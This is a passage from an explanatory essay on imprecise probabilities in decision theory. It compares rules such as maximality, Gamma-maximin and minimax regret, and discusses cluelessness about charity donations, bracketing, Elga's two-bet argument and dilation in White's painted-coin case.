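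Minimax regret, which goes back to Savage and which the economist Charles Manski recommends for public policy, requires the option whose largest regret across the credal set is smallest. An option's regret under a given probability function is the best option's expected value minus its own. At a cost of 2, taking the precaution has its largest regret if p is 0.001, when declining would have been better by 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. Declining has its largest regret if p is 0.2, when the precaution would have been better by 20 − 2 = 18. The rule therefore requires the person to take the precaution.

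In this choice, each of these rules gives the same answer as some single probability. Someone who follows Gamma-maximin takes the precaution at any cost below 20, as she would with a credence of 20%. Someone who follows minimax regret takes it at any cost below 10.05, as she would with a credence of 10.05%, the midpoint of the interval. The two rules disagree at a cost of 15, for example. Following Gamma-maximin isn't the same as having a credence of 20%, because someone who follows it would value a bet that pays 100 if the loss happens at only 0.1, as if her credence were 0.1%.

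These rules give more guidance than maximality, but Mogensen objects that Gamma-maximin forces people to act as if the worst expected value were correct, and that rationality surely doesn't require such pessimism even if it allows it. The rule also makes choices depend more on an interval's arbitrary endpoints. If the precaution costs 19, a person with an upper probability of 20% must take it, but with an upper probability of 18% she must decline. Under maximality, the same change takes her from being permitted to do either to having to decline. Narrowing a credal set can make Gamma-maximin select an option it had rejected, but it never makes maximality permit one it had excluded.

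Minimax regret has a different defect, which is that adding an option the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. At a cost of 11, the largest regret is 10.9 for taking the precaution and 9 for declining, so the rule requires declining. Now suppose the person could instead decline and place a bet that costs 30 and pays 225 if the loss happens. If p is 0.2, this has an expected value of −5, which is better than either of the other options, so the largest regret for declining rises to 15. The largest regret is still 10.9 for the precaution and is almost 30 for the bet, so the rule rejects the bet and now requires the precaution.

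Mogensen knows of no rule that is better than maximality overall, though some are better in particular respects, and he concludes only that maximality cannot be ruled out. Maximality is attractive partly because it does not create a preference where the credal set gives no basis for one. Jon Williamson objects that a person will be paralysed by options she cannot compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credal sets are meant partly to represent such options. A single choice also need not paralyse her, because she is permitted to take either option. Elga's argument about a pair of bets concerns several such choices in a row.

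### Choosing without any probabilities

A person with a probability gap cannot apply these rules, because she has no credal set. Someone who privately thinks 5% and just keeps quiet about it can act on the 5%, but someone who refuses on principle to use a probability is in the same position as the person with the gap. They can only compare outcomes:

| | The loss would have happened | The loss would not have happened |
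|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −c | −c |
| Decline | −100 | 0 |

The least controversial rule for such cases is dominance, which excludes an option if some alternative is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Dominance does not settle whether to take a precaution that costs between 0 and 100, because taking it is better if the loss would otherwise have happened and worse if not.

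The worst-outcome rule, or maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −c with the precaution and −100 without it, so the rule selects any precaution that costs less than 100. A regret rule can also use outcomes instead of expected values. A person who takes the precaution regrets c if it was unnecessary, and a person who declines it regrets 100 − c if the loss happens. The rule selects the option with the smaller possible regret, which is the precaution whenever it costs less than 50. A person who gave the loss a probability of 1/2 would make the same choices, even though the rule uses no probabilities.

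| Rule | Cost of 0.05 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality, with the interval | Take | Either | Decline |
| Gamma-maximin, with the interval | Take | Take | Decline |
| Minimax regret, with the interval | Take | Take | Decline |
| Dominance, no probabilities | Either | Either | Either |
| Worst outcome, no probabilities | Take | Take | Take |
| Outcome regret, no probabilities | Take | Take | Take |

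If the precaution costs 30, declining it has the higher expected value under every function in the credal set, because the expected value of declining is −20 at worst. But the worst-outcome rule requires the precaution, because −30 is better than −100, and so does outcome regret, because a maximum regret of 30 is lower than one of 70. Both rules would require it even if the chance of the loss were one in a billion. If the precaution costs 0.05, taking it has the higher expected value under every function, because the expected value of declining is −0.1 at best. Dominance still permits declining. Without probabilities, a person can follow a rule that ignores how unlikely the loss is, or one that doesn't settle whether to take even a very cheap precaution.

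A wide interval and a refusal to assign a probability permit the same options if the interval includes values on both sides of the action threshold and the person follows maximality. At a cost of 2, maximality and dominance both permit either option. The cautious rules also agree with each other at this cost, though Gamma-maximin compares −2 with −20 and the worst-outcome rule compares −2 with −100. A defender of refusal could fairly say that the interval has not helped with this choice.

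The interval does help with closely related choices. The person with the interval can reject an insurance policy that costs 1 and pays 4, since no probability function in her set makes it worth the price. Dominance doesn't exclude this policy, because it pays more than it costs if the loss happens. A price below 0.1 would settle her original choice, and so would evidence that brought her upper probability below 2% or her lower probability above 2%. Under dominance, only proof that the loss will or will not happen would change the verdict.

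A vacuous interval has none of these advantages. It includes a function that gives the loss probability 1 and one that gives it probability 0, and these two give each option its highest and lowest expected values. Gamma-maximin with the vacuous interval is therefore the worst-outcome rule, as Troffaes notes. Minimax regret similarly becomes outcome regret, and maximality permits both options at any cost between 0 and 100, as dominance does. For this decision, having the interval from 0 to 1 is equivalent to having no probability at all.

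### The Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation

The precaution is a favourable case for ranges, because a person can compare its cost directly with the loss it prevents. Mogensen's example is much less favourable. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. Most people would say that the malaria charity does more good per dollar.

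Mogensen considers a donor who wants only to do as much good as possible, whoever benefits and whenever they live. Such a donor has to count all the consequences of a donation, including those in the distant future. The worry that nobody can do this is known as cluelessness, after a paper by James Lenman (2000). Mogensen's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their long-run effects.
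2. The evidence about these effects is so thin and conflicting that a rational donor's credal set should be widely spread.
3. It should be spread widely enough that some function in it gives the donation to Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
4. If maximality is correct, the donor may therefore give to Make-A-Wish.

Population is one source of uncertainty. Saving children may increase the population, but parents tend to have fewer children when more survive, and studies disagree about which effect is larger. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. It could strain the environment or lead to more inventions, and some philosophers think additional happy lives are good in themselves.

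Any of these effects might slightly change the probability of human extinction. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing it by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a reduction of one in ten million billion is worth as much as saving one child. If members of the donor's committee disagree about whether saving a child raises or lowers the probability of extinction by that much, the possible effect on extinction can outweigh the child's life. An interval for the total effect will then nearly always include both positive and negative values.

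*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses illustrative numbers for the example. The donation to the malaria charity is worth 10 to a child it saves, and the donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to a child whose wish it grants. The value for future generations is −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that they run out is 0.3 after the donation to Make-A-Wish, and between 0.3 and 0.8 after the donation to the malaria charity, because of its possible effect on population.

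The donation to Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If q is the probability that resources run out after the malaria donation, that donation has an expected value of 10 − 100q + 50(1 − q) = 60 − 150q, which ranges from −60 to 15. The two donations have equal expected value at the action threshold, q = 0.36. The interval for q includes values on both sides of this threshold, so maximality permits both donations.

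A more decisive rule would not restore the usual verdict. With these numbers, Gamma-maximin compares 6 with −60 and requires the donor to give to Make-A-Wish. Minimax regret requires the same, since the largest regret is 9 for Make-A-Wish and 66 for the malaria charity. E-admissibility agrees with maximality when there are only two charities, but Mogensen suggests that it might exclude Make-A-Wish if the donor had more options. It would do so if, whatever the problem with bed nets turned out to be, some alternative were always better than granting a wish. If the problem is overpopulation, for example, paying for family planning should be better. Mogensen doubts that there is always such an alternative, because the alternatives could have bad side effects of their own.

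The weakest step is the claim that the donor's credal set should be so widely spread. Mogensen admits he cannot prove this and relies largely on intuition, partly because philosophers have no accepted rule for how wide a credal set should be. A donor who thought saving lives was probably good for the long-run future under every reasonable probability function could reject the third step and still have a range of probabilities. Mogensen also claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, and he is inclined to think the usual view of the two charities is right.

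### Whether this refutes wide intervals

Some philosophers take the result to show that something is wrong with wide intervals. They argue that wide intervals are a bad account of rational belief if they permit a donor who cares only about doing good to pay for a child's day as a superhero instead of saving a life. DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, attributes this reaction to Richard Chappell and to a 2020 paper by David Thorstad and Mogensen himself.

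*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023) treats the same pair of charities as a case of fragile credence, meaning a credence that new evidence could easily change. On this view, a donor can have a sharp but fragile credence that the malaria charity does more good, and she should act on it unless she has time to investigate further. This restores the usual verdict if her best guess favours the malaria charity. Defenders of ranges will ask why the evidence supports that guess rather than a slightly different one that would reverse the choice.

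DiGiovanni argues that the fault lies with the donor's goal. Maximality gives ordinary advice about ordinary goals. Someone who wants to avoid serious injury should use the pavement instead of wandering blindly into the road, because the road is not safer under any plausible probability function. Maximality becomes permissive only when the goal is to produce the best total consequences for everyone, for all time. DiGiovanni also considers it motivated reasoning to start from a moral intuition about charities and work back to a conclusion about how precise a person's beliefs should be.

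This is a good reply to the claim that wide intervals make all choice impossible, but it is less comforting for somebody who doesn't want to give up the ambitious goal. DiGiovanni mainly suggests that such a person can use other reasons to decide between the options that maximality permits. A donor can care a great deal about total consequences and also think that she has a duty to help people who are in danger now, or that some acts are wrong whatever their effects. If her beliefs about total consequences don't favour either charity, she can choose the malaria charity out of duty, without claiming that it will make the whole future better.

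A person who refuses to assign probabilities can also appeal to such reasons, but she has less guidance about when to use them. Suppose the person with the interval [0.001, 0.2] also thinks that people have a duty to take precautions. If the precaution costs 2, her expected values leave the choice open, and the duty can decide it. If it costs 30, her expected values count against it, so the duty would have to be strong enough to outweigh them. The person with no probabilities cannot distinguish these two cases, at least if she relies on dominance.

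Other reasons also have to differ in kind from a small improvement in the consequences, since a discount of 0.1 on the precaution would leave her committee as divided as before. DiGiovanni describes somebody who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower existential risk, and who gives some weight to an open letter supporting a pause with nearly 34,000 signatures. If the number rose to 40,000, she would have slightly more evidence that a pause would help, but she might still not have a settled view. For the same reason, research into easy questions may not help her decide if the result also depends on questions she cannot answer.

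### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues want the donor to keep reasoning about consequences but leave out those she cannot assess. They call this bracketing. In its simpler, bottom-up version, she asks which option is better for each person affected, sets aside everyone for whom her credal set doesn't determine the answer, and adds up the effects on the rest.

The paper's numbers need a small change for this to work. The lowest probability that resources run out after the malaria donation is 0.3, the same as after the donation to Make-A-Wish. So the malaria donation is never better for future generations and is usually worse, which is a settled comparison by the paper's definition. If the malaria donation's range starts at 0.2 instead, that donation is worth between −70 and 20 to future generations, and the donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 5. The donor then cannot say which donation is better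 for future generations, so she leaves them out of the decision. She compares a benefit of 10 to one child with a benefit of 1 to another, and gives to the malaria charity.

Bottom-up bracketing can go badly wrong in other cases. In the following example, nobody has any idea how likely a certain event is:

| | Ann | Bob | Cat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
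| Option A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option B has the higher total whatever happens, but which option is better for Bob, and which is better for Cat, depends on the event. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets them both aside, counts only Ann, and recommends option A. Kollin and colleagues prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups for whom the comparison is settled. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the top-down version recommends option B. In the donation example, the largest such group is the two children, so the donor still gives to the malaria charity. If several groups qualify and different options are better for them, the top-down version may give no answer.

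Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A person with such a ranking might agree to a series of trades that leaves her worse off than when she started. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing avoids this if it is suitably extended to sequences of choices.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what to set aside. With the adjusted numbers, suppose the donor counts the child she could save and the future generations as a single beneficiary. The malaria donation is then worth between −60 and 30 to this beneficiary and the donation to Make-A-Wish is worth 5, so she sets aside both the child and the future generations. Bracketing recommends Make-A-Wish because only the wish remains. Kollin and colleagues call for a fine division of the consequences, which would prevent this particular mistake. They also suggest that dividing by regions of space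 and time may work better than dividing by people, because a donation can affect who is born. The recommendation can depend on which division is used, and choosing the right one is a substantial problem.

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near future over longtermism, roughly the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, Di Giovanni (2025) applies the idea to moral views instead of beneficiaries. Someone unsure which moral view is right sets aside the views that cannot rank her options and follows the rest.

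Bracketing is of little use to a person who has no probabilities at all. In the donation example, the nets are certain to save a child, but a real donor doesn't know whether a particular child would have caught malaria. A donor without probabilities can say that a net is at least as good for that child as no net, but not that it does more good than granting another child's wish, because the net might make no difference. A donor with even a rough range for the number of lives nets save can make that comparison and then set the distant future aside.

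## Arguments that rational choice and learning require a single number

Some sharp Bayesians argue from how people use their credences rather than from evidence or accuracy. They point out that everyone has to act, that a person with a range may turn down free money, and that learning something can widen her range. They direct these arguments at people with credal intervals, but a person who refuses to give any probability also has to act, bet and learn. If an argument works equally well against her, it gives no reason to prefer refusal over a range.

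### Forced choice

The simplest argument has four steps:

1. Everyone has to choose, because doing nothing is also an option.
2. A person's choice shows which option she values at least as highly as the others.
3. If an option's results depend on an uncertain claim, its value to her depends on her credence in that claim.
4. Her choices therefore reveal a sharp credence, even if she says she has none.

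The conclusion doesn't follow from a single choice. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100. If a person takes it and maximises expected value, her credence in the loss must be at least 2%, the threshold for acting, but it could be 3%, 20% or 90%. If she would also decline the same precaution at a cost of 15, her credence must be between 2% and 15%.

Asking her about more prices would narrow this down to a single number only if she had a stable cut-off. She might take the precaution at any price up to 7 on Monday and at any price up to 12 on Tuesday, without learning anything in between. A sharp Bayesian who says that one of these cut-offs must be a mistake is assuming that she ought to have a single number, which the argument was supposed to show.

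The second step is also doubtful. Joyce objects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody can tell when a person's behaviour reveals what she wants without knowing more about her state of mind. Somebody who takes the precaution may think it worthwhile, but she may also be keeping a promise or have tossed a coin. DiGiovanni's *Should you go with your best guess?* makes a similar point about guesses. The person who cannot say whether a pause in AI development would raise or lower existential risk might say "lower" if forced to answer, but she could still regard the answer as arbitrary and not believe it.

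De Finetti's approach avoids the second problem by treating a person's fair betting price as her credence. But she may not have a single fair price, as Smith's approach allows.

### Mild sweetening

Being indifferent between two options differs from having no settled view about which is better. A defender of the argument could reply that this makes no practical difference, since a person in either state picks one. But a small improvement to one option, which philosophers call mild sweetening, can show the difference. The indifferent person will then prefer the improved option, while the other person may still have no preference.

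Suppose someone's credal interval for the next object in the stranger's bag being toothpaste is [0.1, 0.8]. She can choose a toothpaste ticket, which pays $100 if the object is toothpaste, or a lottery ticket, which pays $100 with a known chance of 45%. If she is indifferent, the toothpaste ticket is worth exactly $45 to her, and adding a dollar to either ticket should settle the choice. If she has no settled view about which ticket is better, an extra dollar makes no difference. The toothpaste ticket's expected value ranges from $10 to $80, so it could be above or below the lottery ticket's value, whether that is $45 or $46.

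This can show in her choices. Suppose she refuses to exchange the toothpaste ticket for the lottery ticket plus a dollar, and on another occasion refuses to exchange the lottery ticket for the toothpaste ticket plus a dollar. If she maximises expected value with a sharp credence, the first refusal requires a credence in toothpaste of at least 46% and the second requires one of at most 44%, so no sharp credence fits both refusals. The interval permits both.

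The test is an imperfect guide to what she believes. Someone with a credence of exactly 45% might refuse both exchanges because she finds swapping a nuisance or distrusts the person making the offer. But the test does show that indifference and indecision can lead to different behaviour, contrary to the claim that they never do.

The size of the sweetener also matters. For the person with the interval [0.1, 0.8], adding more than $35 to the lottery ticket settles the choice, because the lottery ticket is then worth more than $80. Someone with a vacuous interval would need more than $55 extra. So would someone with no probability for toothpaste, because she can say only that the toothpaste ticket never pays more than $100. An extra $40 would therefore be enough for the person with the interval [0.1, 0.8] but not for the person who refuses to assign a probability.

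### What representation theorems assume

Representation theorems make the forced-choice argument more rigorous. Savage proved that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a probability function for which she always prefers the option with the higher expected value. One axiom, completeness, requires her to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. A person who has no settled view about the two tickets violates this axiom, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

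Without completeness, similar reasoning leads to a set of probability functions. Suppose a person is sure that she would take the precaution at any cost up to 0.1 and decline it at any cost above 20, but has no settled preference at costs in between. She could complete her preferences by choosing a cut-off from 0.1 to 20. A cut-off of 7, for example, would give her the preferences of someone with a credence of 0.07. Together, the possible cut-offs give the interval [0.001, 0.2]. Kaplan, Joyce and Richard Jeffrey all defended versions of this idea, and Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a representation theorem for incomplete preferences in 1995.

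The dispute is therefore about whether rational people must have complete preferences. Completeness is attractive because a person with complete preferences always knows which of two options she prefers, or that either will do. But it rules out the indecision that Kaplan thinks thin evidence can require. Savage's theorem cannot settle the dispute, since completeness is one of its assumptions.

Even complete preferences may not reveal what a person believes. DiGiovanni points out that the probability function in Savage's theorem need not match the person's beliefs. For example, someone who follows the outcome-regret rule from the last section chooses whether to take the precaution as if the loss had a probability of 1/2, even though she has no opinion about how likely it is.

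The forced-choice argument applies equally to someone who refuses to assign a probability and someone who gives an interval, because both have to choose, and it fails against both for the same reason. But someone who says she has no probability for the loss may take the precaution when it costs 0.05 and decline it when it costs 30. Unless she has some other reason, such as a duty or a rule about worst outcomes, her choices suggest a credence between 0.05% and 30%. This is evidence that she has a rough range or is withholding a number.

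### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that ranges lead to bad decisions when a person faces two choices in a row. Let H be the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers her bet A and, immediately after she accepts or rejects it, bet B:

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value if p(H) = 0.1 | Expected value if p(H) = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
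| Bet B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bets are equivalent to trades in a ticket that pays $25 if it rains. Accepting B is the same as buying the ticket for $10, and accepting A the same as selling it for $15. Doing both makes a profit of $5 whether or not it rains.

For a sharp Bayesian with credence p in rain, bet A on its own has an expected value of 15 − 25p, so she rejects it only if p is at least 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, so she rejects it only if p is at most 0.4. Both conditions cannot hold at once, so she never rejects both bets.

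Now suppose the person has the credal interval [0.1, 0.8] and follows maximality, considering each bet on its own. She may reject A because some members of her committee put the probability of rain at 0.8, and then reject B because others put it at 0.1. She ends up with nothing, when accepting both bets would have given her $5 for certain.

Elga's main premise is that rejecting both bets is irrational for anyone, though someone very confident about whether it will rain may reasonably accept only one. He stipulates that the person offered the bets cares only about money, values each extra dollar equally, knows in advance that both bets are coming and doesn't change her mind about rain. He acknowledges that he has no further argument for the premise and asks the reader to imagine the case vividly.

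He then looks for a decision rule that forbids her to reject both bets. Under the midpoint rule, for example, she would bet as if her credence were 0.45, and so accept both. But she would also have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. It is strange that her evidence should justify such an exact price if it doesn't justify a credence of exactly 0.45.

Moss showed that people who follow the midpoint rule can bet differently from people with sharp credences. Elga had originally thought that the two would bet alike. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true, and a person's interval for each is [0.1, 0.8]. Under the midpoint rule, she values a $100 ticket on each claim at $45, so her separate prices total $135. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the three together are worth $100, and no sharp credences would give those separate prices.

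### Rules that link the two choices

A defender of ranges needs a rule that forbids rejecting both bets but still lets a person reject B when she has not been offered A. One proposal is that acting narrows her credal set. If she rejects A, her interval for rain shrinks from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.6, 0.8], so she has to accept B. Elga objects that this changes her opinion without any evidence. Someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho, or of dry weather by putting on the jacket.

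Another proposal leaves her credences unchanged but says that if she rejects A, rationality requires her to plan to accept B and to keep to that plan. A third proposal says that each refusal is permissible on its own but that refusing both in sequence is not.

Elga objects to the last two proposals using the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, she has rejected A and must now decide whether to accept B. In the other, she faces the same decision about B but was never offered A. She has the same opinion about rain in both situations and would win or lose the same amounts by accepting B. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept B in the first situation while permitting her to reject it in the second. He finds a requirement to keep plans for their own sake no more plausible than a requirement not to break mirrors.

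Some philosophers, known as resolute choice theorists, disagree. They argue that people who keep their plans do better at getting what they want. The two bets seem to support this, since Sally would have been $5 better off with a plan to accept both. Elga's reply is persuasive if rationality concerns only the consequences still open to Sally when she chooses, but less so if a person can also assess a plan before she starts.

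### Looking ahead to the second bet

Another reply needs no special rule about plans. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, and independently Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, argue that a person who follows Gamma-maximin will accept at least one bet if she thinks ahead. With the interval [0.1, 0.8], she can reason as follows:

1. If she accepts A, rejecting B will leave her with A alone, whose lowest expected value is −$5. Accepting B will guarantee $5, so she will accept it.
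2. If she rejects A, accepting B will have a lowest expected value of −$7.50. Rejecting it guarantees $0, so she will reject it.
3. Accepting A therefore leads to $5 and rejecting it leads to $0, so she should accept A and then B.

This rule also treats Sally's two situations alike. She rejects B whether she rejected A or was never offered it. She accepts B only if she already has A, because accepting B then has different consequences.

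Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument does not rule out Gamma-maximin, so his original claim that no decision rule for probability ranges could meet the challenge was too strong. He adds that the rule has surprising consequences in other cases, such as sometimes requiring a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

Chandler's proof requires the person to know what her credal set is, that it will give rain the same interval when B arrives, that she will remember her first choice and that she will choose rationally. These assumptions are reasonable for the ideal person in Elga's case, who knows the whole arrangement in advance, but less reasonable for ordinary people making decisions years apart.

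The same assumptions don't solve the problem for maximality, E-admissibility or interval dominance. These rules often permit either choice about B, so the person cannot work out what she will do about it. Chandler gives an example in which she thinks she is equally likely to accept or reject B whatever she does about A. If her credal set includes a function that is certain of rain, that function gives accepting A an expected value of −$2.50 and rejecting it $7.50. E-admissibility therefore permits her to reject A, and then to reject B as well.

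Accepting both bets is better than rejecting both whether or not it rains, but Chandler points out that the bettor never chooses between those two packages. She first chooses whether to accept A, without being able to bind herself about B. By the time she chooses about B, her decision about A is in the past. Ordinary dominance therefore does not forbid her from rejecting both.

### Permitting the loss and changing one's mind

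Other philosophers accept that a person may reject both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a person with a range can still make reasonable sequences of choices. On their view, a person deciding whether to take bet B should make the best decision she can at that point, and knowing that a different sequence would have been better doesn't help her. They also think the rule that Chandler, Sahlin and Weirich rely on gives counterintuitive results in other decisions.

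This reply is more convincing when the second offer is a surprise. In Elga's case she can see from the start that rejecting both offers will cost her $5, so the objection to rejecting both doesn't depend on hindsight. But Bradley and Steele also argue that Elga's reasoning, if it worked, would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, since anyone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine could pass up improvements in the same way. People who think some values cannot be compared have to accept this kind of risk whatever they think about credences.

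Moss explains how rejecting both could be reasonable. She thinks a person with a range has to act on some sharp credence within it, the one the person "identifies with" at the time, and may later identify with a different one. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) discusses Moss's example of a woman who has to guess whether her elderly mother would be happier living with her or with her sister in a distant city. A psychologist will soon make a recommendation.

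The woman first concludes that her mother will probably be happiest with her. A friend offers her 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and she declines because her mother would enjoy the bus. The next morning, with no new evidence, she is inclined to think her mother would be happier with her sister. Another friend offers her six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and she declines because she will need the miles for visits. If she had accepted both offers, she would have had the same number of miles and one more bus ticket.

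Moss thinks the woman has changed her mind, and that this can be rational even if she knew both offers were coming. However, people usually cannot switch between opposite views within seconds, so someone who rejects both of Elga's bets in quick succession is usually irrational on Moss's account too. This makes the view more attractive, because giving up the $5 seems much harder to excuse than the woman's choices about the bus ticket.

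Lennertz argues that identifying with a credence means accepting a claim about probability for the purposes of a decision. A lawyer preparing a defence can accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Similarly, a builder planning a budget might accept that every subcontractor will charge the top of their estimated range. Someone whose probability interval for rain is [0.1, 0.8] could accept that the probability is 0.3 when deciding what to wear, without believing that her evidence supports 0.3 over 0.4.

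On this view, people act on sharp numbers, as the forced-choice argument claims, but do not believe them. The number is still arbitrary, but choosing one arbitrarily to make a decision seems less objectionable than claiming that the evidence supports it.

Mahtani makes a different objection to several replies to Elga. She argues that people with ranges will bet in an unstable and therefore unpredictable way. Someone whose interval includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold for accepting a bet might accept it one day and reject it the next, with the same evidence and values. This is a serious problem for permissive rules and for Moss, because other people cannot rely on such a person, who may not even be able to predict her own choices. It is less serious for Gamma-maximin, which prescribes a definite response to each bet in Elga's case.

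### The bets and refusing a probability

A person with no probability for rain may also reject both bets, because dominance doesn't settle whether she should accept either one. A wins if it stays dry and loses if it rains, while B does the opposite. If she follows the worst-outcome rule and looks ahead, she avoids this in the same way as someone who follows Gamma-maximin. Accepting A will lead her to accept B and guarantee $5, while rejecting A will lead her to reject B and get nothing. The two bets therefore give no reason to prefer refusing to assign a probability over giving a range.

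How much a person can lose does depend on her interval, though. Suppose she follows maximality, and somebody offers to sell her a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and then offers to buy one from her at a higher price. If her interval is [0.1, 0.8], she may refuse to buy at $11 and refuse to sell at $79, and so pass up a sure profit of $68. If her interval is [0.001, 0.2], which is still fairly wide, the profit she can pass up this way is always less than $20. Somebody who refuses to assign a probability and relies on dominance has no interval to limit the loss, so she may refuse to buy at $1 and to sell at $99, and pass up $98.

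### White's painted coin

The philosopher Roger White's argument is about learning. In the version that Mahtani describes, White knows whether some claim X is true, and you know nothing about it, so your interval for X is [0, 1]. He paints over both sides of a fair coin, then labels the heads side with whichever of "X" and "not X" is true and the tails side with the false one. You know he has done this. He tosses the coin and it lands with "X" facing up.

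Let H be the claim that the coin landed heads, and let Y be the claim that the "X" side is up. If X is true, "X" is on the heads side, so Y means that the coin landed heads. If X is false, "X" is on the tails side, so Y means that it landed tails. Y is therefore true if H and X are both true or both false. The coin is fair and the toss doesn't depend on X, so every function in your credal set gives:

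p(Y) = p(H and X) + p(not H and not X) = p(X)/2 + (1 − p(X))/2 = 1/2

p(H and Y) = p(H and X) = p(X)/2

p(H | Y) = p(H and Y) / p(Y) = p(X)

If "not X" is facing up instead, the same method gives p(H | not Y) = 1 − p(X). Each row of the table describes one member of your committee:

| Credence in X | Credence in heads before looking | After seeing "X" | After seeing "not X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
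| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Before you look, every member of the set assigns heads a probability of 0.5. After you look, your interval for heads widens to [0, 1], whichever side is up. This widening is called dilation. Statisticians including Walley, Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman knew about it before White and were not troubled by it.

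White thinks something has gone wrong, because you know the coin is fair, and seeing a word whose truth you know nothing about doesn't seem to tell you how it landed. You could instead keep your credence in heads at 0.5. But once you see "X", you are certain that H and X are both true or both false, so your credence in X would also have to become 0.5. This seems even worse, because White could give you a sharp credence in anything just by painting a coin.

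### The argument from Reflection

White also appeals to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which says roughly that your current credence should equal the average of the credences you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each. If you are certain that you will have a credence of 0.7 tomorrow after learning more, you should have it now. In the coin case, you know that your interval for heads will be [0, 1] whichever side you see. Reflection therefore seems to require [0, 1] before you look, but you should start with 0.5 because you know that the coin is fair.

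Each function in your credal set obeys Reflection. The function that gives X a probability of 0.2 will change its probability for heads to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and these average to its current value of 0.5. The apparent violation comes from looking only at the intervals. After you see "X", every function gives heads the same probability as X, and after you see "not X", every function gives heads the same probability as not X. The two resulting credal sets are different even though the interval for heads is the same. Joyce and others conclude that Reflection should apply to the whole credal set, and that the case doesn't violate it.

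This answers the formal objection, but it may not remove the feeling that your credence in heads shouldn't change. Joyce also replies that the evidence is relevant. Suppose X is the claim that you have just won the lottery. You are almost certain that X is false, so you are almost certain that White wrote "X" on the tails side. If "X" lands facing up, you should be almost certain that the coin landed tails. If you know nothing about X, the side you see may be strong evidence for heads, strong evidence for tails or no evidence either way. On Joyce's view, your credence in heads becomes imprecise because you don't know which.

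The philosophers Arthur Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler also argue that the evidence changing your credence only appears irrelevant. The formula supports them, because H and Y are independent only for a committee member whose credence in X is exactly 0.5. If every member treated them as independent, your credence in heads would stay at 0.5 and there would be no dilation. White's intuition that the painted side is irrelevant thus seems to depend on treating X as having a probability of 0.5, which a defender of ranges denies.

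Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum think the case of White's coin is confusing because it involves learning that two claims are both true or both false, which has surprising effects even with sharp credences. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 in each of two unrelated claims. The probability that both are true is 0.81, and that both are false is 0.01. If you learn only that they are both true or both false, your credence in each should rise to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Few people would expect this information to support either claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that every case of dilation can be explained this way, but the example gives us less reason to trust our intuitions about White's coin.

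Richard Bradley adds that some of the imprecision was there before the toss. Your credence in heads was sharp, but your credence in heads given that "X" is up was already [0, 1]. Looking at the coin made this imprecision relevant to heads. A group of people with different sharp credences in X would likewise agree about heads before looking and disagree afterwards, without any of them having made a mistake.

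These replies make dilation fairly easy to accept as a description of what you believe, but they don't show that it is harmless when you make decisions.

### The value of free evidence

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who has sharp credences and maximises expected value. She can always ignore the evidence and make the choice she would have made without it, and sometimes the evidence will lead her to a better one. Dilation creates exceptions for people whose credences are ranges.

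Suppose you can bet on White's coin, winning $10 if it landed heads and losing $8 if it landed tails. Before you look, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $8 = $1, so you should accept it. After you look, your interval for heads is [0, 1] and the bet's lowest expected value is −$8. If you follow Gamma-maximin, you will reject it whichever side you see. Knowing this, you should be willing to pay up to $1 not to look. Elga mentions this kind of result in his errata and credits Seidenfeld with first showing it.

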